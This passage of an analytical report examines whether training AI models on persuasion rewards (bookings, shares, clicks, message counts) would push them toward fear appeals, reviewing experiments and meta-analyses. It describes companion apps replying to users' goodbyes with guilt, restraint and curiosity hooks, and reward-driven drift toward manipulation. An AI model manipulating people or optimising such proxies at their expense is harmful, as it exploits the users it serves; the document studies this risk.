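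The overall figure is 19.7 points, so the four strategies in the middle must average about 19. Emotional activation and anticipated regret therefore probably did somewhat better than facts about the issue and somewhat worse than planning, though either could be near one end of the range.

Facts about the issue ranked first for changing opinion but last for getting people to sign. If the reward counts compliance, the case therefore loses its most prominent strategy and has to rely on planning instead, which is arguably the opposite of alarm. A model that helps someone decide to call the clinic on Tuesday after breakfast gives practical instructions, which Bigsby and Albarracín count as self-efficacy information. Impact efficacy resembles response efficacy because it gives reasons to think that acting will work. If the case is right, training would keep the efficacy information from a fear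 appeal and drop the threat.

Research on other kinds of messages gives this prediction some support. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 US residents to take part in climate advocacy. Although climate change offers plenty of material for threats, the most consistently effective approach stressed what people can achieve together and how good acting feels. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach and colleagues, 2025) found that outrage predicted how widely petitions spread but not how many people signed them.

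All eight strategies raised signing, and the differences between them were small, with effects falling within a range of 7.5 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on a comparison between any two is roughly four points. The five-point gap between planning and issue information is probably real, but the gap of about two points between planning and the average of the middle four strategies could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the choice of strategy may matter less for action than getting people to engage at all.

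Even a small advantage can change which strategy a model favours after training. In the clinic example, with β at 0.01, the selection formula multiplies the odds of using a strategy by 2.7 if it has a one-point advantage. If planning's true advantage were 2.2 points, a model that initially used planning and emotional activation equally often would end up using planning about 90% of the time. But if emotional activation were really the better strategy and planning had come out ahead by luck, the same formula would shift the model toward emotional activation.

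### Raising money with evidence of impact

The largest effect on behaviour comes from the last of the experiments with human experts, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model, Claude Opus 4.6, with professional fundraisers. The 18 fundraisers were canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Either a canvasser or the model talked by text with people who had each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated.

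The researchers told the model to use impact-efficacy information, or concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The model raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6%, a difference of 14.7 points, or about 15 pence per person. The model persuaded slightly more people to give something (6 points more), and those who gave also gave more.

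This gives some support to the view that evidence of impact can move people to act, but the experiment did not compare strategies. The model had the same instructions throughout, and it differed from the canvassers in many ways besides strategy, including how quickly it could write. A model told to describe starving children might also have beaten the canvassers. After the conversations, people rated the model above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms they were asked about, including emotional activation and anticipated regret, neither of which was in its instructions. The biggest differences were on planning (15 points), commitment (13 points) and impact (10 points). Since the model scored higher on everything, some of the difference may reflect a general impression of having been convinced.

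When the researchers contacted the same people about four and a half months later and gave them another £1, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated this time. If the model's persuasion reward had been based on the first donation, the model would still have received it in full.

### A contest without a fear appeal

The case depends on comparing information and planning with fear appeals, which none of these experiments did. The 2025 prompts covered information, storytelling, social norms, moral reframing, deep canvassing and parliamentary debate, but included no instruction to describe a harm facing the listener. Lin and colleagues coded their election conversations for 27 strategies, which included stimulating anger and enthusiasm but not fear. In the petition study, emotional activation meant empathy and outrage on behalf of others. Anticipated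 regret comes closest to fear, but the only threat is that the person will feel bad later. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, measured fear cues and compliance in the same conversations.

The causes tested left little room for fear. The petitions in the eight-strategy comparison were mostly about harm to someone other than the reader: farmed pigs, people seeking asylum, children in poverty, disabled children, trees. Opposing facial recognition or economic inequality might be partly a matter of self-protection, but voting reform frightens few people. The first petition study included nuclear war and climate change, but it didn't compare the eight strategies. The donations to Save the Children were also for other people's children. For causes like these, a persuasive model would have little use for fear even if fear worked very well on people who were themselves at risk. Bowel cancer screening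 concerns the reader's own risk, so the ranking of strategies may not carry over to it.

It may not carry over to more demanding acts either. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the £1 in the donation experiment was money people had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues note that more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated, might respond differently. Harder tasks could favour planning, because they involve more obstacles that a plan could address. They could also favour threats, if people need a strong reason to take them on.

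Optimization could also favour information and planning alongside fear appeals. In the petition study, the model that could mix methods got the best result, and people who talked with it reported more of nearly every reaction that the single strategies were meant to produce. The clinic's first letter already combines a threat in its opening sentences with a phone number at the end. If a threat gives people a reason to act and a plan makes acting easy, training could increase both at once. Evidence that planning works would then be a reason to expect fear appeals to come with efficacy information, but it would not be evidence against a drift toward them.

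Finally, participants in these studies were all paid for their attention and had to exchange at least two messages with the model, so a dull opening did little harm. The clinic's letter has to compete with the rest of the post. If the clinic counts bookings per letter sent, people who throw the letter away unread lower the reward as much as people who read it and decide against screening. An alarming first line could then raise the reward by getting more people to read the letter, even if only the plan further down persuades them.

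## The case that the choice of reward decides the outcome

A third view is that whether a model drifts toward fear appeals depends on which kind of persuasion its developers reward. Persuading people can mean getting them to open a message, pass it on, say they will act, act once or keep acting, and a message that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. For example, a clinic might get different letters from a model rewarded for bookings per letter sent than from one rewarded for bookings per letter read.

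In one sense this has to be true, because the selection formula depends only on each message's reward and original probability. The claim is substantial only if rewards that developers might realistically choose would rank frightening messages differently. The petition experiments are some evidence for this, since the conversations that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, but none of the strategies tested was a fear appeal. Other researchers have scored frightening messages on several outcomes at once.

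### One frightening message, four outcomes

Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 messages and exercises that behavioural scientists had proposed for encouraging action on climate change. Each of the 59,440 participants, from 63 countries, got one of the 11 or, as a control, a passage from *Great Expectations*. They then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task of searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished, up to eight.

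One of the 11 was a fear appeal in what the researchers call a "doom and gloom" style. It told readers who worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", even within a young adult's lifetime. Its effect varied with the outcome measured.

| Outcome | Effect of the "doom and gloom" message | Largest effect of any of the 11 |
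|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share | 12.1% higher | The same message |
| Belief in climate change | No clear rise among liberals or conservatives | 2.3%, from making climate change feel closer |
| Support for climate policies | No fall overall, but lower among people with doubts about climate change | 2.6%, from writing a letter to a future generation |
| Trees planted | Fewer | None beat the control |

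The result for belief comes from *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which splits the tournament's data from 60 countries by political leaning. The paper also shows that the message lowered conservatives' support for climate policies and that liberals who saw it planted fewer trees.

Suppose a developer rewarded sharing, and people shared frightening messages at a rate five percentage points higher than other messages. With β at 0.01, the selection formula would raise frightening messages from 10% to 94% of the model's output. A developer who rewarded tree planting would push the model away from frightening messages.

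Willingness to share can be a poor guide to which message makes people act, even if it helps a developer identify committed people. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that participants who were willing to share also planted more trees under all 12 conditions, but this link shows only that committed people tend to do both. The message that increased sharing the most still reduced planting.

Participants agreed to share a fact about meat and dairy, not the frightening text itself. The result suggests that alarmed people are more willing to post about a subject, which is only indirect evidence that alarming messages spread.

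The second is that the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for this, some interventions still reduced planting and five increased it, but the "doom and gloom" message was not one of the five. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that dwelling on the consequences of climate change may have made planting a single tree seem futile. If they are right, the lack of information about how people's actions can help may have been as much of a problem as the threat.

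Other interventions also contained threats. The one that made climate change feel closer described recent disasters in participants' region and asked how climate change would affect their family and friends. It also fits the definition of a fear appeal because it emphasizes susceptibility. It raised belief more than any other intervention and, like the "doom and gloom" message, reduced tree planting. A reward for belief might therefore favour threats that feel close over lurid ones.

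### More anxiety, same intentions

*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety…* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) tested milder threats on a similar scale, with 15,929 people in 84 countries between April and September 2020. Everyone read the same four recommendations, such as wearing a mask and isolating after exposure to the virus. Half saw them with a gain frame, in which following the steps would protect them and others. The other half saw a loss frame, one version of which read, "You can get sick and endanger the health of others". Since this describes a harm to the reader, it is a mild fear appeal as well as a loss frame.

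| Outcome | Loss frame compared with gain frame |
|---|---|
| Anxiety (1 to 5) | 0.28 higher |
| Intention to follow the steps (1 to 7) | 0.03 higher, not significant |
| Support for government measures (1 to 7) | 0.04 higher, not significant |
| Choosing to learn more about COVID-19 | 1.2 points lower, not significant |

The rise in anxiety was nearly one and a half times the difference between people who reported personal exposure to COVID-19 and people who did not, and it appeared in all 162 analyses the researchers tried. The loss frame may even have made people less likely to choose to learn more, the only outcome that resembles behaviour. Most of the alternative analyses found a significant drop in that choice, though always of less than four points.

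A model rewarded for stated intentions would get almost no signal from these readers. If trainers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, the difference of 0.03 would become 0.005. With β at 0.01, that would raise the share of loss frames from 10% to about 15%. But the true difference could easily be zero or slightly negative. Training would then leave the model with roughly as many loss frames as before, along with the anxiety they cause.

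The average answer on intentions was already 6.47 out of 7, so there was little room for any message to improve it. A threat might have more effect on the people the clinic writes to, who have not booked. However, attitudes to policy barely changed, even though they had plenty of room to.

### Keeping people in a conversation

A model that talks with people can also earn its reward from the conversation itself. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. Five of the apps responded to the goodbye with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

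The team then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the six replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
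|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Guilt: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 70 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 74 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 43 |

A reward for the number of messages users send would favour guilt and restraint over a polite farewell, while a reward for keeping customers would probably penalize both tactics. Anger helps explain the difference. In the researchers' analysis, it accounted for some of the extra messages but did not keep people in the chat longer, which suggests that their replies were short and irritated. The team also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and a reward based on message count would increase with each of these protests.

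The fear-of-missing-out reply worked by making people curious and described no harm, so it is not a fear appeal despite its name. It still suggests that a better reward might not remove manipulation, because it kept people talking the longest without increasing their intention to leave. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. A fear appeal that readers did not recognize as pressure might also do well under both rewards.

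The study supports the claim that rankings change with the measure, but it provides little evidence about fear. The restraint reply comes closest, and one participant answered it with "Are you threatening me?" The figures for leaving measure only the intentions of people judging a fictional app. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the real apps' replies came from training, developers' instructions or something else, so the audit is not evidence that optimization produced them.

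### An algorithm rewarded for pills taken

One trial let an algorithm choose between frightening and reassuring messages based on what people did each day. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes the REINFORCE trial, in which 60 people with type 2 diabetes received electronic pill bottles that recorded when they were opened. For six months, 29 of the patients also received a daily text message chosen by the algorithm.

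The algorithm did not write anything. It selected from 128 prepared messages by deciding on five features:

- framing, which could be positive (the benefits of taking the medication), negative (the consequences of not taking it) or neutral
- feedback on how many days the patient had taken the medication in the past week
- a mention of loved ones
- whether the message was a reminder or gave information
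- a question for the patient to reflect on

The daily reward was the fraction of the previous day's doses that the patient had taken. The algorithm used these rewards and the patients' characteristics to learn to predict which message features would work for which patients. Its options included negative messages that described the effects of untreated diabetes, which are fear appeals.

Patients who got the messages took more of their medication than the control group, by 13.6 percentage points after adjustment for differences between the groups, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 27.1 points. The control group got almost no messages, so the trial shows that the whole program helped, but not how much the algorithm's choices added.

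The algorithm favoured negative framing at first, but over time it sent neutral or positive messages to more patients. This shift away from fear is the closest thing to a direct observation of drift under a reward for repeated compliance.

However, patients took more of their doses on days with a negative message (81.1% on average) than on days with a positive one (76.1%), and adherence was especially high when negative messages came two days in a row. One possible reason is that negative messages were most common early in the trial, when the new pill bottles may themselves have made patients more careful. Lauffenburger and colleagues suggest that differences between patients and the order of the messages may also have contributed. But negative messages may really have worked better, and the algorithm, which learned from only 29 people, may have been wrong to use them less.

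### Where fear gains and where it loses

The table combines these results with the headline tests and the fundraising emails.

| Outcome rewarded | Main evidence | Does fear gain or lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Click | In Upworthy's headline tests, fear words slightly lowered clicks | Loses slightly |
| Share | In the climate tournament, the "doom and gloom" message raised willingness to share more than any other | Gains |
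| Stated intention | In the COVID-19 experiment, loss frames made almost no difference | Neither |
| One act | The "doom and gloom" message reduced tree planting, but an alarming subject line raised the most money for Obama | Mixed |
| Repeated act | In REINFORCE, the algorithm moved away from negative framing | Probably loses, on weak evidence |

In the table, fear words did slightly worse at getting clicks, the response that takes the least effort. That result doesn't support a simple version of this view, in which fear appeals work better for responses that take less effort.

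The rows also differ in more than the reward. They cover news stories, climate change, a pandemic, an election and diabetes, and "fear" means a word in a headline in one row and a long description of catastrophe in another. Some of the variation between rows could come from these differences. The climate tournament is the most useful evidence because it tested the same message on every outcome. The message clearly increased sharing but reduced tree planting, although its length may explain part of the reduction.

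### What developers can afford to measure

Even if the reward decides the outcome, developers may not choose freely among rewards. They will usually pick one that is quick and cheap to measure. If such rewards favour fear, a model would drift toward fear appeals even though a better reward would have prevented it.

Meta chose clicks as the reward for AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a reward model on past ads that differed only in their wording, so that it preferred the version that got more clicks. Meta then trained the language model to score well with that reward model, subject to a KL penalty. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who used AdLlama got a click rate 6.7% higher than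 those who used a model trained only to imitate good ads.

Advertisers generally want sales more than clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use clicks as a proxy because purchases are too rare and noisy to work with. Rarer outcomes require larger samples. For each kind of letter, the clinic needs about 6,500 readers to detect a difference between rates of 20% and 22%, but it would need about 160,000 if the rates were 1% and 1.1%.

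Slow outcomes are even harder to use as a reward. The clinic can count bookings within days, but it may have to wait weeks to learn who attended, and a year or more to learn who came back for the next round. By then it may have sent several more batches of letters. Bad effects, such as readers opting out of future messages, can also appear too late to affect training.

Developers can't easily make up for this with expert judgment. In a forecasting study linked to the climate tournament, academics and members of the public tried to predict how the interventions would affect Americans. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. A developer who rewards a model for shares because they seem likely to lead to action is making a similar guess.

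The objection is right about the incentives, but it does not show that rewards that are quick and easy to measure favour fear. AdLlama's reward was clicks, and the best evidence on clicks is slightly against fear, though it comes from headlines, not ads. The objection is stronger for a model rewarded for shares, or for small donations in the hours after an email. It is weaker for the clinic, which can observe the act it cares about almost as quickly as it could observe a click.

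Some businesses also have a financial reason to consider long-term effects. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas warned developers that manipulating users who say goodbye could drive them away and lead to bad publicity or legal trouble. So far that has not been enough to change companion apps, which lose many users over time and still often try to stop them from leaving.

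Technology can make slow outcomes easier to measure. REINFORCE could reward pill-taking every day because the bottles reported it automatically. Few persuaders have an equivalent. A charity can see each monthly donation, but a campaign that wants people to vote can't see whether they do until election day, when it is too late to change the messages.

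## Do fear appeals change what people do?

Whether training would favour fear depends heavily on how well fear appeals work. In an experiment Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published in 1953, American high school students heard one of three lectures on dental hygiene, ranging from mild to very frightening. The mildest lecture changed the students' reported habits the most, and the most frightening one changed them the least.

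Janis and Feshbach suspected that strong fear makes people defensive. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three reactions they identified, any of which could follow from the clinic's letter. Readers may stop paying attention, or become hostile to the sender and reject the letter's arguments. They may also avoid the subject afterwards by forgetting the letter, losing interest in it or deciding that bowel cancer isn't that serious.

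If every frightening message had these effects, training on compliance would soon eliminate such messages. But many later experiments found that fear appeals worked, so researchers looked for a theory that could explain both results.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the best-known theory of this kind, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. According to the model, readers make two judgements before they respond to a threat. For the clinic's letter, the process would go like this:

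1. The reader judges the threat: how bad bowel cancer is, and how likely they are to get it. If the danger seems trivial or remote, they ignore the letter.
2. If the threat seems serious enough, the reader judges efficacy: whether screening would protect them, and whether they could go through with it.
3. If both answers are yes, the reader controls the danger by booking an appointment. If either answer is no, the reader controls the fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or rejecting the letter.

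*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who respond to a warning by convincing themselves that they can text safely, which reduces their fear but not the danger. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, looking for more information counts as controlling the danger, even if the person hasn't acted yet. A reward based on bookings would treat a reader who is still looking into screening the same as one who has thrown the letter away.

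The model concerns what readers believe, which can differ from what a message tells them. Bigsby and Albarracín explain that people who get no efficacy information rely on past experience and existing beliefs. A frightening letter with no phone number might therefore work on someone who has been screened before but not on someone who dreads clinics.

Tannenbaum and colleagues separate two hypotheses about fear appeals that lack efficacy statements. The strong hypothesis is that these appeals backfire, so that people comply less than they would have otherwise. The weak hypothesis is that they work less well than appeals with efficacy statements. If the strong hypothesis were true, training would tend to remove these appeals. If only the weak one were true, the model could keep using them wherever it had nothing better to write.

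### The average effect in 248 samples

To test these and other predictions, Tannenbaum and colleagues searched for experiments up to February 2015 and considered 430 articles. A study qualified if one group received a message designed to frighten, a comparison group received a less frightening message or none, and the researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The 127 qualifying articles contained 248 separate samples, with 27,372 people in total.

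The team expressed each result as d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Across all samples, d averaged 0.29 in favour of the fear appeals, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. In the 71 samples that measured fear, the messages raised it by 1.00, a much larger effect than they had on persuasion.

| Kind of study | Average d | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
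|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| One-time act | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Repeated act | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |
| General population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |

Fear appeals worked about twice as well with an efficacy statement, but they also worked without one, which supports the weak hypothesis. They were also about twice as effective for one-time acts, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising. This supports the case for drift at the clinic, because booking is a single act. But Tannenbaum and colleagues caution that studies of one-time acts may differ from the others in ways they did not code.

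The effect was also larger in samples with more women, rising by about 0.03 for every 10-point increase in the percentage of women. The effect was 0.47 in collectivist countries such as Japan and South Korea and 0.26 in individualist ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the team did not count this as a difference.

By the same rule, students and the general population did not differ either. But the rule is stricter than a direct test. A rough comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.02, so a gap this large would be unusual if the two groups responded alike. With dozens of comparisons, one such result could still be luck. But the clinic writes to people in their fifties, and the average participant in these studies was 23, so the lower of the two averages may be the safer one to use.

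The subject of the message is a less reliable guide to how well fear works. For cancer prevention, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.16 across 26 samples. Bigsby and Albarracín, who reused about half of the same database and analyzed only intentions and behaviour, found an effect of 0.55 for cancer across 16 comparisons. Depending on which figure they used, a developer would expect fear to work unusually badly or unusually well in messages about cancer.

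The team also analyzed attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately, grouping the messages by which part of the threat they stressed. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for d.

| Part of the threat | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 0.06 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.42 |
| Susceptibility only | −0.51 to 1.47 | 0.15 to 0.59 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
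| Both | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.63 |

The clearest effect on behaviour came from messages that stressed both how bad the harm was and the reader's own risk. Messages that stressed only how bad the harm was changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour could have been zero. The intervals overlap too much to be sure this difference is real, but if it is, rewarding a model for bookings would favour telling readers that they are personally at risk over dwelling on how people die.

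Making a message more frightening may not help either. In the 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (d = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). They also did no worse, so these experiments don't confirm Janis and Feshbach's finding. These figures suggest that rewarding a model for compliance would not make its descriptions more or less lurid.

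### From d to a booking rate

Tannenbaum and colleagues converted odds ratios to d by dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81. We can reverse this formula to turn d into a booking rate. An effect of d corresponds to an odds ratio of exp(1.81 × d), which is about 1.69 for d = 0.29.

Suppose 20% of people would book without a fear appeal, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.69 gives 0.42, or a rate of about 30%. With the average effect for the general population, 0.14, the rate would rise to only 24%.

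Albarracín, the senior researcher on the meta-analysis, said in the University of Illinois press release *There is something to fear* (2015) that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", though the effect is small. The average effect of 0.29 doesn't support the doubling. It corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.69, which can multiply a probability by at most 1.69.

Even the rise from 20% to 30% may overstate the effect of a real letter. The average of 0.29 combines attitudes and intentions with behaviour, and people who intend to book don't always do so. In about four fifths of the samples, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message, before they had much time to forget or change their minds.

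Some other worries have less support in the data. Effects were about as large in field studies (0.31) as in laboratory studies (0.25), and they were not consistently weaker after longer delays. Unpublished theses and conference papers gave results similar to those in journals, and statistical tests found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

A bigger problem is that the results vary widely. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 for the true effects. If those effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.29, about a quarter are negative. Bigsby and Albarracín report much less variation in their sample, but their figure appears to come from a model that already adjusted for some of the differences between studies.

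Training could exploit this variation. Unlike a health agency that prints one leaflet, a model trained on people's responses can write many threats and repeat the ones that work. So models could drift toward fear appeals even if the average fear appeal has a modest effect, provided the best threats work much better than the rest. But training could also find unusually effective messages of any other kind, such as reminders.

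### When researchers recorded behaviour

Experiments that measured behaviour give less encouraging results. Peters, Ruiter and Kok call threatening communication "at best an ineffective method for behavior change". Their earlier meta-analysis, published in 2013, found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31.

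There are only six studies, but their design suits the question about training unusually well. They compare a strong threat with a weak one, with the same strong efficacy information in both conditions. At the clinic, that would mean comparing the first letter in the earlier table with a milder letter that still explained why screening works and how to book. If d = 0.31 held there, and 20% of readers responded to the milder letter, about 30% would respond to the frightening one. The result from these six studies is probably the best support for the case for drift in the research on fear appeals. However, the same three researchers also found an overall effect of fear on behaviour of only 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero.

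Reviews of fear appeals on a single subject are mostly discouraging. Earl and Albarracín's 2007 meta-analysis of HIV prevention found that fear-inducing arguments made people feel more at risk but lowered condom use, whereas counselling and testing increased it. Both sides of the debate cite this study. Peters and colleagues use it as evidence against threats, while Bigsby and Albarracín list it among the meta-analyses that found positive effects overall.

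Carey and colleagues' 2013 meta-analysis of 13 driving experiments with 3,044 people, *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, found that threats aroused a great deal of fear (a correlation of 0.64) but had no reliable effect on driving. Earlier meta-analyses had combined road safety threats with other kinds of campaign or with threats about other risks, such as smoking, which could have hidden the lack of a reliable effect on driving.

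Fear appeals seem to work less well for repeated acts, such as driving safely and using condoms. Vaccination is closer to the clinic's single appointment. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covers 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 or later. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information and talk to others about vaccination. Only one article, an experiment by Sato and Takasaki, measured behaviour. They showed people a tetanus flipchart with or without a fear appeal, and about as many got vaccinated either way.

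The review shows how easily a developer could overestimate fear appeals by basing a model's reward on intentions or word of mouth. Dozens of studies found favourable effects on those outcomes, but the one study that measured vaccinations had a null result, which is too little evidence to settle whether fear appeals increase vaccination.

### The dispute about backfiring

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) disagreed in an article subtitled "The false belief in fear appeals". They argued that people who confront the consequences of their behaviour change it only "under specific, rare circumstances". People who believe they can cope may follow the advice, while others become defensive.

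Much of the argument concerned smokers, who often doubt that they can quit. In a reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, John Malouff says the case against fear appeals rests on this doubt and on a lack of convincing experiments showing that threats work for people with low self-efficacy. If this case is right, graphic warnings on cigarette packs frighten the people least able to respond well.

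Seven replies appeared in 2018. Brewer, Hall and Noar argued that pictorial warnings on cigarette packs increase quitting, and White and Albarracín argued that fear appeals change behaviour in laboratory experiments. But several critics agreed that warnings would work better with information that builds people's confidence. Kok's group replied that everyone now accepted that threats have small effects at best on people with low efficacy, unless something else raises their efficacy. The researchers still disagreed about whether threats have no effect on these people or a harmful one.

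The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues coded whether the message contained an efficacy statement, while Kok's group was concerned with whether people believed they could act. A student who reads a frightening text about seat belts doesn't need to be told that they are easy to fasten. Threats without an efficacy statement can therefore have a positive effect even if threats fail when people feel helpless.

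Some of the experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' database fit that claim well. Wong and Cappella (2009) studied 555 smokers and found that a strong threat had an effect of 0.81 on intentions to quit when the message also built efficacy, and −0.01 when it did not. Smalec and Klingle encouraged people with bulimia to seek help. One message told them that asking for help would be easy, and another warned that admitting the problem to a stranger would probably be difficult. The effect of the threat was 1.40 with the encouraging message and −0.60 with the discouraging one, though each figure comes from only 22 people.

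Other experiments don't fit this pattern. In a 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux, a threat with no efficacy message made inactive women much more willing to exercise (effect size 1.42), slightly more than a threat with both kinds of efficacy message did (1.22). Each estimate used 40 women, so the difference between the two could be chance, but the threat clearly worked without an efficacy message.

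The same database contains apparent cases of backfiring. Skilbeck, Tulips and Ley found in 1977 that women followed dietary advice less closely after a more frightening message, with effects of −0.99 after one exposure and −1.23 after several. The conclusion that fear appeals do not backfire is about the averages for each category of message, act and audience, so an individual fear appeal could still have made people less likely to comply.

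In 2022, Bigsby and Albarracín tried to settle the role of efficacy by separating the kinds of information that earlier reviews had grouped together. They collected 84 papers with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, and required a measure of intentions or behaviour, so studies that measured only attitudes no longer counted. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31. The effect was 0.35 when they included evidence that the recommended act works, compared with 0.18 when they didn't. Assuring people that they could carry out the act made no clear difference.

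This result fits poorly with the extended parallel process model, which predicts that people need both kinds of efficacy. It also weakens the case that training would favour planning, since planning advice mostly helps people carry out an act. But two thirds of the comparisons contained no self-efficacy information, and only one paper varied it independently of other information. Telling people "you can do it" also helps them less than working out which day to call, and the researchers suggest that the assurances may have been weak.

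In 19 comparisons, experimenters kept the threat high and varied the efficacy information. Adding it raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79, more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals. By the conversion above, that would raise a booking rate from 20% to 51%. A clinic's letter would probably gain less from a sentence about early treatment, because some of the comparison messages actively undermined efficacy. Still, optimizing for persuasion would strongly push a model that already wrote threats to add reasons to believe that the remedy works.

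### Fear compared with what?

These averages are less help in predicting drift, because training compares fear appeals with everything else the model can write.

Where a study offered several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues chose the one with the least fear. Their first choice was people who had seen no message, followed by people who had seen a neutral message, then people who had seen a milder threat. None of the three types was a rival message written to be as persuasive as possible without fear. This approach makes sense for measuring what fear appeals do, but it tends to compare them with weak competitors. In the dissertation that led to the article, Melanie Tannenbaum planned to check whether the type of comparison mattered. Tannenbaum did not expect it to, but thought a mild threat might narrow the gap by persuading people too.

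Suppose that 20% of people book with no letter and 30% book after a fear appeal, as d = 0.29 would imply. If 28% book after a plain letter, fear has the same two-point advantage as in the first worked example and its share grows, but if 32% do, its share shrinks. The meta-analysis is compatible with both results because it compares fear appeals with no letter.

The fear appeal also has to do better than messages that the untrained model hardly ever writes. Suppose the model starts with three kinds of letter:

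| Kind of letter | Booking rate | Share before training | Share with β = 0.01 | Share with β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28% | 89% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Fear appeal | 30% | 10% | 24% | 2% |
| Planning | 33% | 1% | 48% | 97% |

With the stronger penalty, the share of fear appeals more than doubles, because they get more bookings than the plain letters that made up most of the original output. The share falls to 2% with the weaker penalty, because most of the output is then planning letters, which get the most bookings. The booking rates are invented, but they show that fear appeals can work better than the typical alternative and still work less well than the best one. Light training might therefore produce a drift toward fear appeals that heavier training would reverse.

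Studies may also overstate the effect of fear. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that experimenters may, intentionally or not, write more persuasive texts for the fear condition than for the comparison. They suggest this because fear appeals seemed to work even when the text cast doubt on the remedy, with an effect size of 0.23. A frightening text may be longer, more vivid or better argued than a neutral one, and a model could learn to write that way without frightening anyone.

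Few experiments have compared a fear appeal with good advice that contains no threat. Bigsby and Albarracín describe a 2008 experiment by Nabi, Roskos-Ewoldsen and Carpentier that did. Among men who felt well informed, a message with only efficacy information persuaded more than either a strong or a weak fear appeal. Women who felt well informed responded about equally to all three messages. The result suggests that threats may add little for people who already know the danger. Many people who have ignored earlier screening invitations could be in that group.

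Even studies designed to separate threats from advice can omit the comparison between advice alone and advice with a threat. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) tested three versions of an online course on preventing diseases such as diabetes and cancer. One version contained only threats, and the other two combined threats with advice on coping, in opposite orders. The experiment could show the effect of adding advice to a threat, but without an advice-only version it could not show whether the threat made the advice more effective.

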